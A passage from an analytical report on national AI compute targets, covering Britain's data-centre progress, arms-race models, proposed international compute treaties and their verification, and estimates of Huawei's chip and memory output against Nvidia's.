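The Tony Blair Institute criticises the government's plans for delivery more strongly. In July 2025 it judged that Britain was unlikely to reach 6 GW by 2030 at the current pace. British industry paid four times as much for electricity as American industry, and some projects faced a ten-year wait for a grid connection. The Institute also found that the National Energy System Operator (NESO), which plans the electricity system, expected much less demand from data centres than DSIT did. NESO's plan for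 clean power by 2030 included no data centres beyond those already in the pipeline in 2024.

The institute thinks NESO's forecast is too low, but DSIT's could equally be too high. Either way, a 6 GW target does little good if NESO, which plans the grid, is preparing for less.

### Britain's progress by late 2026

Britain still had only about 2 GW of data-centre capacity in November, according to *Data centres*, a House of Commons Library briefing for MPs (Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues, 2026). The briefing describes the 2030 target as around 6 GW of data-centre capacity, without limiting it to AI. If that is the target, Britain has to add about 1 GW a year, and it has added roughly 0.1 GW since 2024. It isn't yet behind McKinsey's medium supply scenario, which puts capacity at 2.1 GW in 2026 and expects most of the growth from 2028 onwards.

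Developers say they want to build far more than the 6 GW target. *173 проекта на 14 ГВт* (ServerNews, 2026) reports that the consultancy Barbour ABI counted 173 British projects totalling more than 14 GW. The queue for grid connections is larger still. *Britain's data centre boom is a queue* (Anthony, GridteamAI, 2026) cites a July consultation by the energy regulator Ofgem that lists about 315 data-centre projects requesting 73 GW, including forty requesting at least 500 MW each. Many of these requests are presumably speculative, but even if two-thirds disappeared, as American industry insiders expect when developers have to pay, about 24 GW would remain, four times the target.

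*UK digital infrastructure just tripled on paper, not on site* (Stan, 2026) reports that actual spending on digital infrastructure was £11.2 billion in 2025, 4% less than the year before, according to official statistics. Some announcements also overstate what is new. When the government created a growth zone in north-east England in September 2025, it said the zone could attract up to £20 billion. *Zoned by the Applicants* (EuropeanPowell, 2026) reports that the campaign group Spotlight on Corruption learned from a freedom of information request that this sum was DSIT's estimate of the investment needed to use the site's electricity, and that ten large data centres there already had planning permission. EuropeanPowell advised on the group's report.

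Present demand is also uncertain. McKinsey assumed that demand in 2024 equalled supply, at 1.8 GW, and its medium scenario has demand reaching 2.9 GW in 2026. If that were right, Britain's 2 GW of capacity should be full. *Inside the reality of Britain's data centre boom* (Alexander, 2026) mapped the sector and found that much of today's capacity is unused. This suggests that McKinsey's starting point was too high, but it doesn't refute the forecast, because some of the empty space may be unsuitable for AI and some British demand is probably going abroad.

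The public programme has barely begun to expand. A minister told Parliament in April 2026 that Isambard-AI had about 5,448 Nvidia chips and Dawn about 1,024 Intel chips, the same as in July 2025, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). An unofficial tracker, *UK public-sector AI compute*, put total capacity that month at 22 of the planned 420 AI exaflops. If capacity is still at that level at the end of 2026, it will have to slightly more than double every year to reach the target.

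University of Cambridge's *Government funding boost for Cambridge supercomputer* describes one expansion under way, a £36 million project to increase the AIRR's capacity there sixfold by spring 2026. That would bring the national total to only about 27 AI exaflops. In August the government added the chipmaker AMD to its list of partners, but *AI Research Resource* (2026), the government's page on the programme, still described access through the same two machines. Most of the money is due after 2027, so slow early growth was part of the plan.

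The government has also tried to speed up private construction. Under the voluntary covenant of October 2026, "strategic" data centres that meet tests on energy, jobs and local benefits get help connecting to the grid faster. Clark and colleagues add that the most important projects may use on-site generators, such as gas turbines, while they wait. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Draft National Policy Statement for Data Centres* (2026) sets out planning policy for the largest sites and is open for comment until 8 January 2027. A committee of MPs began examining it on 4 December, according to UK Parliament's *National Policy Statement for Data Centres Committee launches call for evidence* (2026).

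### How the EU, India and South Korea set their numbers

The European Union has based its best-known target on the size of leading AI machines. In its AI Continent Action Plan of April 2025, the European Commission proposed up to five "AI gigafactories", each with more than 100,000 advanced chips, about four times as many as in the largest public AI centres it was then setting up. Facilities of that size are meant for training very large models, a use that Britain left out of its forecast. Another of the Commission's aims, closer to the British approach, was to at least triple the EU's data-centre capacity in five to seven years and meet the needs of European businesses and public bodies by 2035.

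India started with a smaller public pool. In March 2024 its cabinet approved at least 10,000 GPUs for start-ups and researchers, to be provided in partnership with private companies, and announced the number without a demand forecast. By mid-2025 the pool had more than 34,000, so the original figure worked as a minimum that officials could raise as suppliers came forward.

South Korea's government wants the country to be one of the world's top three AI powers, a goal that depends on what other countries do. In October 2025 Nvidia announced that the government and four large Korean companies would deploy more than 260,000 of its chips, with up to 50,000 for the government's programme. That total combines separate purchase plans, each based on what the buyer hoped to use or could afford, so it is a poor guide to how much computing South Korea would need if it lost access to foreign data centres.

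## The case for restraint and agreed limits

Even a forecast of need, like Britain's, rises when other countries build more. American and Chinese planners respond to each other more directly, and supporters of restraint argue that this can leave both worse off. If the United States has ten times China's compute and both countries double their stocks, the lead is still 10 to 1, but each has paid for twice as much hardware, and any dangers of advanced AI arrive sooner. *Neglecting the Sustainability of AI is Fuelling a Global AI Arms Race* (2025) compares the buildup to the nuclear arms race because countries are adding capacity even where its near-term purpose is unclear.

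Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, describes AI competition between two countries as a prisoner's dilemma. In his example, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause AI development and 1.0 if both race. If one advances and the other doesn't respond, the first gets 3.2 and the second 0.6. Each country therefore does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither raced.

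In Gan's example, which uses illustrative numbers, pausing together gains each country 1.5, with 0.9 from a lower risk of catastrophe and 0.6 from lower development costs. A government that saw no extra danger in racing would count only the 0.6. One that expected large benefits from better AI might see no gain at all, because the example leaves out the benefits of getting useful AI sooner.

### Richardson's arms-race equations

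Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and pacifist, developed the classic mathematical model of an arms race between the world wars. If x and y are two countries' stocks of compute, his equations are:

yearly change in x = k·y − a·x + g

yearly change in y = l·x − b·y + h

The first term is the first country's reaction to its rival. It adds *k* units a year for every unit the second country has. The next term is the burden of upkeep and replacement, which reduces the first country's build-up by *a* units a year for every unit it already owns. The constant *g* is what it would add each year even if neither country had anything yet. Richardson had grievances and ambitions in mind, but for compute it would mostly be ordinary demand. The letters *l*, *b* and *h* are the second country's equivalents of *k*, *a* and *g*.

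The two stocks settle at a stable balance if a × b is greater than k × l, so that the burdens outweigh the reactions. If k × l is greater and the constants are positive, both stocks grow without limit.

Suppose each country starts with 10 units, adds 6 a year for its own reasons and has a burden rate of 0.4. If each reacts at a rate of 0.2, a × b is 0.16, which is larger than k × l at 0.04. In the first year each country adds 0.2 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 + 6 = 4 units. The additions then shrink until both stocks approach 30, where the three terms cancel out. If the countries ignored each other, both would level off at 15, so the rivalry doubles their stocks without giving either an advantage.

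If both react at 0.5 instead, k × l rises to 0.25 and the race runs away.

| Year | Each country's stock, reaction rate 0.2 | Each country's stock, reaction rate 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 14 | 17 |
| 2 | 17 | 25 |
| 5 | 23 | 53 |
| 10 | 28 | 122 |
| 20 | 30 | 411 |

One country's restraint can be enough to prevent this, because the condition depends on the product of the two reaction rates. If one country reacts at 0.5 and the other at 0.2, k × l is 0.1 and the race settles at 90 units for the first country and 60 for the second. The restrained country therefore ends up with two-thirds of its rival's capacity, which few governments would accept without something in return.

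Richardson's equations fit compute poorly, mainly because companies buy most of it to make money. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the hundreds of billions of dollars in announced data-centre investment as a bet by developers that computing power will remain important. Most American construction belongs in Richardson's constant g and would continue even if China built nothing.

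The burden term may even have the wrong sign. If a larger stock of chips brings in the revenue to buy more, as supporters of outbuilding expect, the model can produce runaway growth without any foreign rival. American developers also compete with each other at least as closely as with Chinese ones.

The equations describe governments better. China's preference for domestic chips and OpenAI's appeal to an "electron gap" are both reactions to a rival. But estimating k, the strength of such a reaction, would require separating what American companies build because of China from what they would have built anyway, which is hard because both have grown at the same time.

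### Clancy and Naugle's feedback loops

Clancy and Naugle include more causes than Richardson and pay more attention to physical limits. In their model, growing use of AI takes up chips, electricity, water and skilled staff. A shortage of any one of them leads to investment, and the new capacity lets demand grow until the next shortage. If the capacity doesn't arrive, demand falls and growth stops.

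Some shortages take longer than others to fix with new capacity. In most of the United States, for example, a grid connection takes longer than a new chip factory, so a country that responds to both shortages at once could have the chips well before the power to run them. Foreign chips, models and workers can postpone these limits, but relying on them makes a country less independent.

Rivalry adds another loop, because if a government starts to judge its AI power against a rival's, it devotes more workers, electricity, water and infrastructure to AI, and the rival does the same. In Richardson's equations, a country can respond only by adding to its own stock. Clancy and Naugle also let it degrade the rival's through military strikes, cyberattacks, economic pressure or interference with supply chains. A country could also run information campaigns that amplify local opposition to the rival's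 data centres and the power and water projects they need. Such campaigns might work well in the United States, where many communities already oppose these projects.

The model is qualitative. Its diagrams show which factors increase or reduce others, but not how strongly or after how long, and the researchers haven't fitted it to data. Their growth curves are hypotheses, and the model leaves out efficiency improvements. It is useful for finding weak points that planners have missed, but it can't predict whether the United States or China will reach its limits first.

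### Data centres as military targets

Iran's attack on two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates on 1 March 2026 showed that degrading a rival's capacity is practical. Clancy and Naugle, citing news reports, add that debris from a downed drone damaged a third site in Bahrain and that the damage caused regional outages. A month later Iran listed Microsoft, Google, Nvidia and other American companies as military targets. It then threatened to destroy the $30 billion Stargate data centre in the UAE, but didn't do so.

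Large data centres are attractive targets because they can't move, are easy to find and hold a lot of value in one place. A one-gigawatt site costs tens of billions of dollars, while the drones that could damage it are cheap. The more armed forces depend on AI, the more an enemy gains by hitting the machines that run it.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that the vulnerability of AI projects to sabotage could deter a race. They reason that the first state to build AI far beyond human ability might be able to dominate the others, so its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. The rivals would start with spying and cyberattacks and, if those failed, strike data centres. Because every state would expect this, none would make the attempt. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of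 mutual assured destruction.

Outbuilding a rival may be worth less than it seems, since a lead big enough to be decisive also gives the rival a reason to attack. But to attack, the rival would have to notice the build-up in time, judge correctly that it was decisive and be willing to risk war. A data centre that serves millions of paying customers looks much like one that is training a dangerous model. The strikes in the Gulf prove that data centres are vulnerable, but they are weak evidence that one nuclear power would bomb another's data centres.

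### What a treaty would limit

Agreed limits would be a less dangerous way to prevent a decisive build-up. The most detailed draft agreement comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that expects superhuman AI built with current methods to cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would stop AI from becoming more capable, possibly for decades.

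The proposed treaty would ban any training run that uses more than 10^24 arithmetic operations in total, a third of what DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Smaller runs above 10^22 operations would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility within 120 days. Governments would update their registers of these clusters at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips.

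The limit of 16 chips follows from the limits on training. At 8-bit precision and 50% utilisation, 16 H100s do about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second. They would take a week to reach 10^22 operations and about two years to reach 10^24, so a small hidden cluster would be too slow to be worth using.

Under the treaty, existing chips could keep running existing models, and factories could keep making chips that inspectors could track. The treaty wouldn't cap each country's total compute. But the coalition's council, initially just the United States and China, could limit yearly production to what was needed to replace old chips and expand modestly, in which case the two rivals would be planning their capacity jointly.

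*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares this draft with other proposals. Three of them also set numerical limits: *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, all from 2025. The table converts their limits on speed into H100s at 16-bit precision.

| Proposal | Largest training run, operations | Largest cluster allowed | Cluster size that triggers monitoring or licensing |
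|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | no limit | 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | none stated | none stated |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 | 10,000 H100s | 100 H100s |
| Aguirre | 10^27 | 100,000 H100s | 1,000 H100s |

Even the largest of these clusters would draw only about 130 megawatts of IT load, far less than the gigawatt campuses now under construction.

### How inspectors would check

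Koopmanschap and Barten divide verification into three tasks. Inspectors would have to stop misuse of declared chips, track new chips from the factory, and find any chips a country had hidden.

Scher and colleagues would monitor declared chips with resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, and measurements of power and network traffic. Inspectors could also rerun a sample of the declared work to see whether it gave the same result. Because training depends on fast links between chips, slow cables could restrict a data centre to running finished models. If inspectors still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

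New chips are fairly easy to track because TSMC makes most of the advanced processors, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. China's own chip industry complicates this, but an advanced chip factory is difficult to hide.

Hidden chips are the hardest problem in verifying an agreed limit. Koopmanschap and Barten found that satellites can reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100s, by their large cooling equipment. In one test, an image classifier found every site above that size and missed all four below it. A site with 1,000 H100s uses the same sort of cooling as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container. The researchers couldn't rule out that a government actively hiding a site could conceal one with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

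A hidden site matters more when the treaty's limit is lower. At 16-bit precision and 40% utilisation, 10,000 hidden H100s could reach 10^24 operations in about three days, but would need about eight years to reach 10^27. A higher limit is therefore much easier to verify, but it would permit far more powerful models.

Any fixed limit also weakens as methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, so they would also ban some AI research. Inspectors would then have to monitor thousands of researchers through interviews, intelligence and whistleblowers.

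### Why an agreement might not last

A pause becomes harder to police if the countries' computing power keeps growing. Gan assumes that the follower is six months behind and that compute doubles every six months. If both countries paused and the follower cheated from the first day, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, longer than its six-month lag because it could no longer copy new advances from the leader. If it started cheating a year into the pause, it would need only 8.6 months, and if it started after two years, 5.7 months.

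The leader therefore has less and less time to detect cheating and respond, so both countries have to pay for closer monitoring. In the example, monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, while doubling it means the agreement is never worth the cost. Gan's test case, the AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, calls for a five-year pause from 2035. A limit on chip production like the one Scher and colleagues propose should help, because a cheater would have less new computing power.

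Imperfect monitoring can still discourage cheating. At the start of the pause, a 32% chance of detection is enough, because a cheater's expected payoff would then be 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, the same as for complying. But an attempt to cheat would still succeed 68% of the time, so a government that feared a single success could be disastrous would want a much higher chance of detection.

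The benefit of pausing is also uncertain. In Gan's simulation, unrestrained racing has an 80% chance of catastrophe. A two-year joint pause cuts this to 7% if the first country to reach the most advanced stage can end the danger from the other's programme. If the other programme carries on, the pause cuts it only to 79%.

### The replies

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that China would cheat on agreed limits while American courts made American companies comply, and that limits would help China catch up by slowing the United States. They consider AI almost impossible to inspect because the same model can draft a legal brief or a phishing campaign. (They disclose that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, largely wrote the section containing this argument.) They want the United States to build as fast as possible and deny China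 chips, tools and cloud access.

The dual-use objection is weaker against limits on hardware, since inspectors would count chips and measure training runs rather than judge what a model is for. Dodge and Hochberg cite smuggling and cloud rental as proof that enforcement can be evaded, but their own policy also relies on controlling hardware, so the same evasion would undermine it. Their concern about trust is harder to answer, because a treaty would require each country to believe what it saw inside the other's data centres, and Koopmanschap and Barten don't examine how the two governments would check each other's enforcement.

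Detection also achieves little if nobody acts on it. Dodge and Hochberg point out that other governments knew Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles and did too little to stop it. Scher and colleagues cite more encouraging precedents, including the hundreds of on-site inspections under the 1991 START nuclear treaty. But those inspectors counted missiles, which are harder to hide than a container of chips and don't become more capable when someone writes better software.

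Whether America keeps its lead depends on the form of the agreement. Scher and colleagues accept that America would give up its lead under their treaty, which would cap training compute below what DeepSeek has already used and so make most of America's extra compute useless for new models. A pause like Gan's would instead freeze the capability gap, which China might refuse.

Scher and colleagues cite the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty as a precedent for declaring and scrapping weapons. The treaty limited Japan to three-fifths of the large-warship tonnage allowed to either the United States or Britain, but Japan later withdrew. A similar ratio for compute would be harder to agree on, because the current ratio is disputed and each government would prefer a different way of counting.

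Countries outside the agreement could also build AI computing capacity. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States and China stopped, another country would catch up within a couple of years. Their treaty would therefore ban sales of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to non-members by default, while members could still buy chips under supervision. This gives countries a strong incentive to join as long as they can't make advanced chips themselves. The sales ban would do less to restrain a country that already had a large stock of chips, particularly if better methods kept increasing what those chips could do.

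## Whether chips, memory or electricity limits each side

All these strategies depend on what limits each country's computing capacity. Outbuilding China works only if American companies can power the chips they buy, and withholding chips works only if China can't soon make enough of its own. Many analysts describe the two countries as having opposite shortages. *The Mirror Scarcity 镜像稀缺* (2026), for example, describes the United States as short of connected electricity for its chips, and China as having a huge grid but too few chips to use it.

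The evidence is strong that chips limit China, though the scarcest part of a Chinese AI chip is its memory rather than its processor. The main limit on the United States is less clear. American companies are short of both chips and sites with power, and which shortage is worse seems to have changed within a year.

### What Huawei can make in 2026

Huawei designs the Ascend series, China's leading AI chips. In a study of Huawei's roadmap, Epoch AI estimates that the company will produce 1.5 million of them in 2026, while Nvidia will produce 5.9 million chips. Huawei's newest model, the Ascend 950, performs 8-bit arithmetic at only half the speed of an Nvidia H100. Measured in H100-equivalents, the estimated output is about 880,000 for Huawei and 23 million for Nvidia. Huawei's total is less than 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% at the extremes of the confidence intervals.

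Epoch AI arrived at 1.5 million by working out how many chips each of Huawei's sources of memory could support.

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Memory | Approximate H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower, cheaper memory, probably Chinese | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled by 2025 | 330,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM | 120,000 |
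| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 40,000 |

(The last column counts a 950 as half an H100 and a 910C as three-quarters, so it adds up to slightly less than 880,000.)

The first row shows how Huawei has designed around the shortage. The 950PR handles the stage of inference in which a chip processes the user's request. That stage needs a lot of arithmetic but relatively little memory traffic, so slower memory does less harm. Huawei saves its scarce HBM for the 950DT, which trains models and generates the answers.

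A little over 40% of Huawei's computing power in 2026 depends on foreign HBM, most of it from a stockpile. Chinese companies had bought 13 million stacks by the time American controls took full effect at the end of 2024. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, an analysis by Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) for the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that Samsung shipped seven million of them in the month between the announcement of the controls and the deadline. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Its figure for smuggled memory is much less reliable, because Epoch infers the volume from unexplained jumps in two distributors' revenue.

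### Why memory runs short before wafers

A finished AI chip needs processor dies and memory stacks in fixed proportions:

finished chips = the smaller of (working dies ÷ dies per chip, memory stacks ÷ stacks per chip)

Each of Huawei's 910C chips uses two dies and eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Patel and colleagues expected CXMT, China's largest memory maker, to produce about two million HBM stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 chips. They thought Huawei could have made more than five million chips if memory were unlimited.

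Huawei's Ascend chips need only a small part of SMIC's advanced capacity. Patel and colleagues estimate that capacity at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. A standard wafer fits about 140 dies of the size used in Huawei's 950. If half of them work, slightly better than the share Epoch AI reported for SMIC in 2025, each wafer yields 70 dies, enough for 35 two-die chips. Making 1.5 million chips in a year would then take about 3,600 wafers a month, or 6% of SMIC's 2026 advanced capacity. SMIC's advanced lines are nearly full, but they also make phone processors, and SMIC could shift some of that capacity to AI chips.

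HBM production is harder to expand. The manufacturer has to stack eight or more memory dies and connect them through thousands of tiny vertical channels, and a fault in one layer can ruin the whole stack. CXMT makes large amounts of ordinary memory, but HBM takes up only about 9% of its wafers in 2026, according to SemiAnalysis estimates cited by Epoch AI. CXMT would need different equipment to convert more of its lines, and ordinary memory is selling well.

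The estimate of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM may already be too high. Downing (2026) reports in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* that no Chinese maker was yet producing HBM in volume in late November. If CXMT and its smaller competitor XMC supplied none, Huawei's 2026 output would fall by about 14%. That would barely change the comparison with Nvidia, but it casts more doubt on forecasts for later years, which depend on Chinese memory.

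Huawei also sells chips with memory under its own brand and hasn't explained who makes that memory. *Huawei Teases Custom HBM With Twice the Data Pins* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in February 2027 Huawei will present a custom HBM design with 4,096 data connections, twice as many as the current standard. The design could make each memory stack faster, but Huawei would still need a factory that can produce millions of stacks.

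### How the published estimates differ

The most widely quoted comparison comes from *China's AI Chip Deficit*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. Its aggressive case assumes that Huawei's production is double what the author, McGuire, considered likely. In that case, he calculates, Huawei would produce 5% of Nvidia's computing power in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

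| Estimate | Huawei chips, 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | Share of Nvidia's computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McGuire, median case | 400,000 | 1 million | 2 million | Under 3%, falling to 1% in 2027 |
| McGuire, aggressive case | 800,000 | 2 million | 4 million | 5%, 4% and 2% |
| Patel and colleagues, no smuggled memory in 2026 | 805,000 | 250,000 to 300,000 | | |
| Epoch AI | 800,000 | 1.5 million | | Under 4% in 2026 |

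Huawei's output in 2025 was probably close to McGuire's aggressive case of 800,000 chips, because two other estimates are almost the same. Patel and colleagues published theirs three months before McGuire described 800,000 as twice the highest public estimate, and Epoch AI settled on its estimate later. For 2026, Epoch AI's estimate is midway between McGuire's two cases.

Patel and colleagues' estimate for 2026 is far lower than Epoch AI's because it covers only chips with Chinese HBM. Epoch AI's estimate for those chips is almost the same, at 240,000. The other 1.26 million chips in its total use slower memory, smuggled HBM or what remains of the HBM stockpile, which Patel and colleagues expected to run out by the end of 2025.

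The deeper disagreement is about SMIC. McGuire notes that the 950 is less powerful than the older 910C and suggests that Chinese factories may be struggling to make advanced processors. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to have ample capacity by the end of 2025. They also note that Chinese negotiators asked Washington to relax its controls on HBM, but didn't ask for lithography machines or more access to TSMC. That request is good evidence that Chinese officials considered the memory shortage most urgent. It also means that controls on memory would limit Chinese output more in the next year or two than further controls on processor factories would.

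Huawei is far behind Nvidia in all of these estimates. McGuire calculates that even if Huawei made a hundred times as many chips in 2027 as in 2025, it would produce less than half of Nvidia's computing power.

### If China gets more memory

Chinese production of HBM should grow quickly. SemiAnalysis, whose forecast Epoch AI uses, expects CXMT to increase the wafers it devotes to HBM from 30,000 a month at the end of 2026 to 100,000 at the end of 2028. If Huawei had only Chinese HBM, it would produce just under one million H100-equivalents in 2028, about 1% of Nvidia's output. Even at the ends of the confidence intervals most favorable to Huawei, Nvidia's total would be more than 20 times as large.

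Epoch AI splits the gap into two factors that multiply together: how much working HBM each company has and how much arithmetic it gets from each gigabyte.

| Nvidia's advantage over Huawei with Chinese HBM only | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Working HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Arithmetic per gigabyte of HBM | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total arithmetic | about 200 times | about 100 times |
| Total memory bandwidth | 71 times | 32 times |

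More memory closes much of one gap between Huawei and Nvidia, but another grows because Nvidia's processors improve faster. Huawei compares better on memory bandwidth, which matters more for serving finished models, but the chips it produces in 2028 still provide only 3% of Nvidia's total.

Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM in 2028 as Chinese factories supplied to it, Huawei's output would rise to about 11 million H100-equivalents, or 11% of Nvidia's. Epoch AI calls this implausible because the memory would cost over $40 billion at $15 a gigabyte.

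Smugglers' prices in late 2026 make it even less plausible. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) quotes a Shenzhen broker who said that one stack of HBM3E, a recent type, had gone from several hundred dollars to about $4,000 in a year. At 24 or 36 gigabytes a stack, that is $111 to $167 a gigabyte, so the same quantity of memory would cost roughly $300 billion to $450 billion. Some of this memory gets through, according to a report by The Information that Stan cites, when a firm attaches Korean HBM to processors too weak to need a licence, ships the packages to Hong Kong, and has workshops on the mainland melt the solder and remove the memory. Many stacks crack in the process.

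The same report says that Huawei's next flagship chip, the 960DT, will run largely on Samsung and SK Hynix memory, and that Huawei has asked some customers to find the memory themselves. The report relies on anonymous dealers and gives no volumes. If it is right, Huawei doesn't expect Chinese HBM to be good or plentiful enough even for its next generation of chips.

By 2030 the memory shortage could be much less severe. In an optimistic scenario, Epoch AI assumes that Chinese factories process two million memory wafers a month and use 30% of them for HBM. Huawei could then make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents a year. But Patel and colleagues expect CXMT to reach only 490,000 wafers a month in 2030. If CXMT also used 30% of its wafers for HBM and there were no other suppliers, Huawei's output would be closer to 3 to 4.5 million a year.

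### When the processor becomes the limit

Once China has enough memory, Huawei's weaker processors will limit it more. American and allied export controls keep the best lithography machines out of China, so SMIC can fit only about half as many transistors on each square millimetre as TSMC. Epoch AI expects that disadvantage to last until at least 2030. Nvidia's best chip does about seven times as much 4-bit arithmetic as Huawei's Ascend 950, and the gap should grow to about 17.5 times in 2027.

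Huawei plans to double performance with each of its next two generations, mostly by using larger dies or putting more of them in a package. Larger dies are more likely to contain a defect. If 70% of dies work at 137 square millimetres, the size of a Huawei phone processor, the share that works at 800 square millimetres would be:

0.70^(800 ÷ 137) ≈ 12%

Huawei's longer-term answer is to stack one layer of processor circuits on another, which it calls LogicFolding. But a stacked chip works only if both layers work. At the same defect rate, about half of the two-layer phone chips would work, but only 1 to 2% of the large AI chips would. Huawei is therefore starting with phones and doesn't plan to use LogicFolding in an Ascend chip until 2030. Nvidia expects to ship stacked processors in 2028, with denser circuits in each layer.

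### A supply check on China's 2030 target

The 1.7 million H100-equivalents a year that China needs for its 2030 target, at 16-bit precision, is about twice what Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. (The earlier comparison, based on Feith's figures, gave at least four times, because his range for Huawei is much lower.)

Other Chinese companies fill part of the gap. DIGITIMES's *China high-end AI accelerator market 2026* (2026) forecasts that Chinese vendors will ship 2.123 million high-end AI chips in 2026, with Huawei supplying over half. Subtracting Epoch AI's figure of 1.5 million for Huawei leaves about 620,000 for the other vendors, but they would ship about 1.06 million if Huawei's share were only just over half. Their chips vary in performance, but 0.3 to 0.5 H100s per chip seems reasonable, since that range runs from Nvidia's old A100 to the Ascend 950.

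| Source of new chips in 2026 | Million H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Huawei | 0.88 |
| Other Chinese makers | 0.2 to 0.5 |
| Licensed Nvidia H200s | 0.09 |
| Total without smuggled chips | 1.2 to 1.5 |
| Smuggled chips, if about 0.3 million arrive | 0.3 |
| Total | 1.5 to 1.8 |

The smuggling figure is the least certain. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents for all chips smuggled through 2025, and the table is based on the assumption that about half that number will arrive in 2026.

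China's supply in 2026 is therefore close to the pace it needs, but only with foreign chips and memory. The total also fits the growth in China's official statistics, about 1.3 million H100-equivalents annualized. Chinese factories probably produced more than Grunewald's forecast assumed.

2027 looks like the hardest year for China. The stockpile that supports most of the 910Cs will be gone, Nvidia has stopped selling H200s to China, and CXMT will still be expanding. By 2028, Huawei could make nearly one million H100-equivalents with Chinese HBM. Epoch AI assumes that 35% of CXMT's HBM will go to other Chinese designers by then, enough for perhaps 450,000 more H100-equivalents if their chips use memory about as well as Huawei's. Another 750,000 chips with slower memory would add almost 400,000 H100-equivalents, for a total of about 1.8 million, though Huawei's published plans don't include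 slower-memory chips after the 950PR.

China can reach the target without adding the same amount of compute every year. It needed another 7.2 million H100-equivalents after September 2026, and Huawei's 2030 output would supply over 40% of that even on the lower estimate. The target therefore looks achievable with mostly Chinese chips if CXMT's expansion succeeds, but growth may be slow in 2027 and much faster at the end of the decade. Having to replace worn-out chips would make the target harder to reach.

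### How much electricity China can offer

*China's electricity advantage in the AI race* (Yew and Wen, 2026) puts China's electricity generation in 2025 at 10.6 trillion kilowatt-hours, 2.4 times that of the United States. According to *US vs China*, an unsigned online dashboard, China added about 540 gigawatts of generating capacity that year and the United States added about 60. China plans to add another 1,500 gigawatts from 2026 to 2030, an average of 300 a year, which is well below what it added in 2025 but still about five times what the United States added.

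Meeting the 2030 computing target would take little of China's electricity. China would need about 13 million chips like the 910C to reach 9,800 exaflops. Each would draw about 1.7 kilowatts, including servers, networks and cooling, so together they would need 23 gigawatts. Over a year they would use about 200 billion kilowatt-hours, 2% of what China generated in 2025. David Fishman, an analyst of Chinese electricity, told Fortune (2025) that in China the supply of power for AI isn't even a question.

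China has enough electricity to run far more chips than it can make. Its electricity is part of the reason Elon Musk has predicted that it will "far exceed the rest of the world" in computing power, but chip production is the tighter limit. Nvidia could produce nearly 100 million H100-equivalents in 2028. To run that much computing on chips like Huawei's 910C, China would need about 230 gigawatts, or 19% of its average generation in 2025. Electricity would then be a serious constraint, but Huawei would first have to produce more than a hundred times as much computing power as it does now.

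### Where extra power stops helping

Huawei makes up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 system links 384 910C chips, while a comparable Nvidia rack links 72 Blackwell chips. Specifications that Epoch AI collected in 2025 show the drawbacks of this approach.

| | CloudMatrix 384 | Rack of 72 Nvidia B200s | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit arithmetic, petaflops | 289 | 162 | 1.8 |
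| Power for the chips, kilowatts | 269 | 72 | 3.7 |
| HBM, terabytes | 49 | 14 | 3.6 |

Huawei's system does more arithmetic but uses about twice as much electricity for each operation. China can afford the extra electricity because it adds little to the cost. At Inner Mongolia's price of 0.35 yuan per kilowatt-hour, powering a 910C and its share of the other equipment costs about 5,300 yuan a year, while the card itself sells for more than 110,000 yuan.

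Huawei's CloudMatrix system makes up for weaker processors by using more electricity, which China has in abundance, and more memory, which it lacks. The system uses about twice as much high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for each operation as Nvidia's comparable rack. McGuire estimates that even in his aggressive case Huawei could build fewer than 5,000 CloudMatrix systems by 2027, while Nvidia makes almost 300,000 comparable racks.

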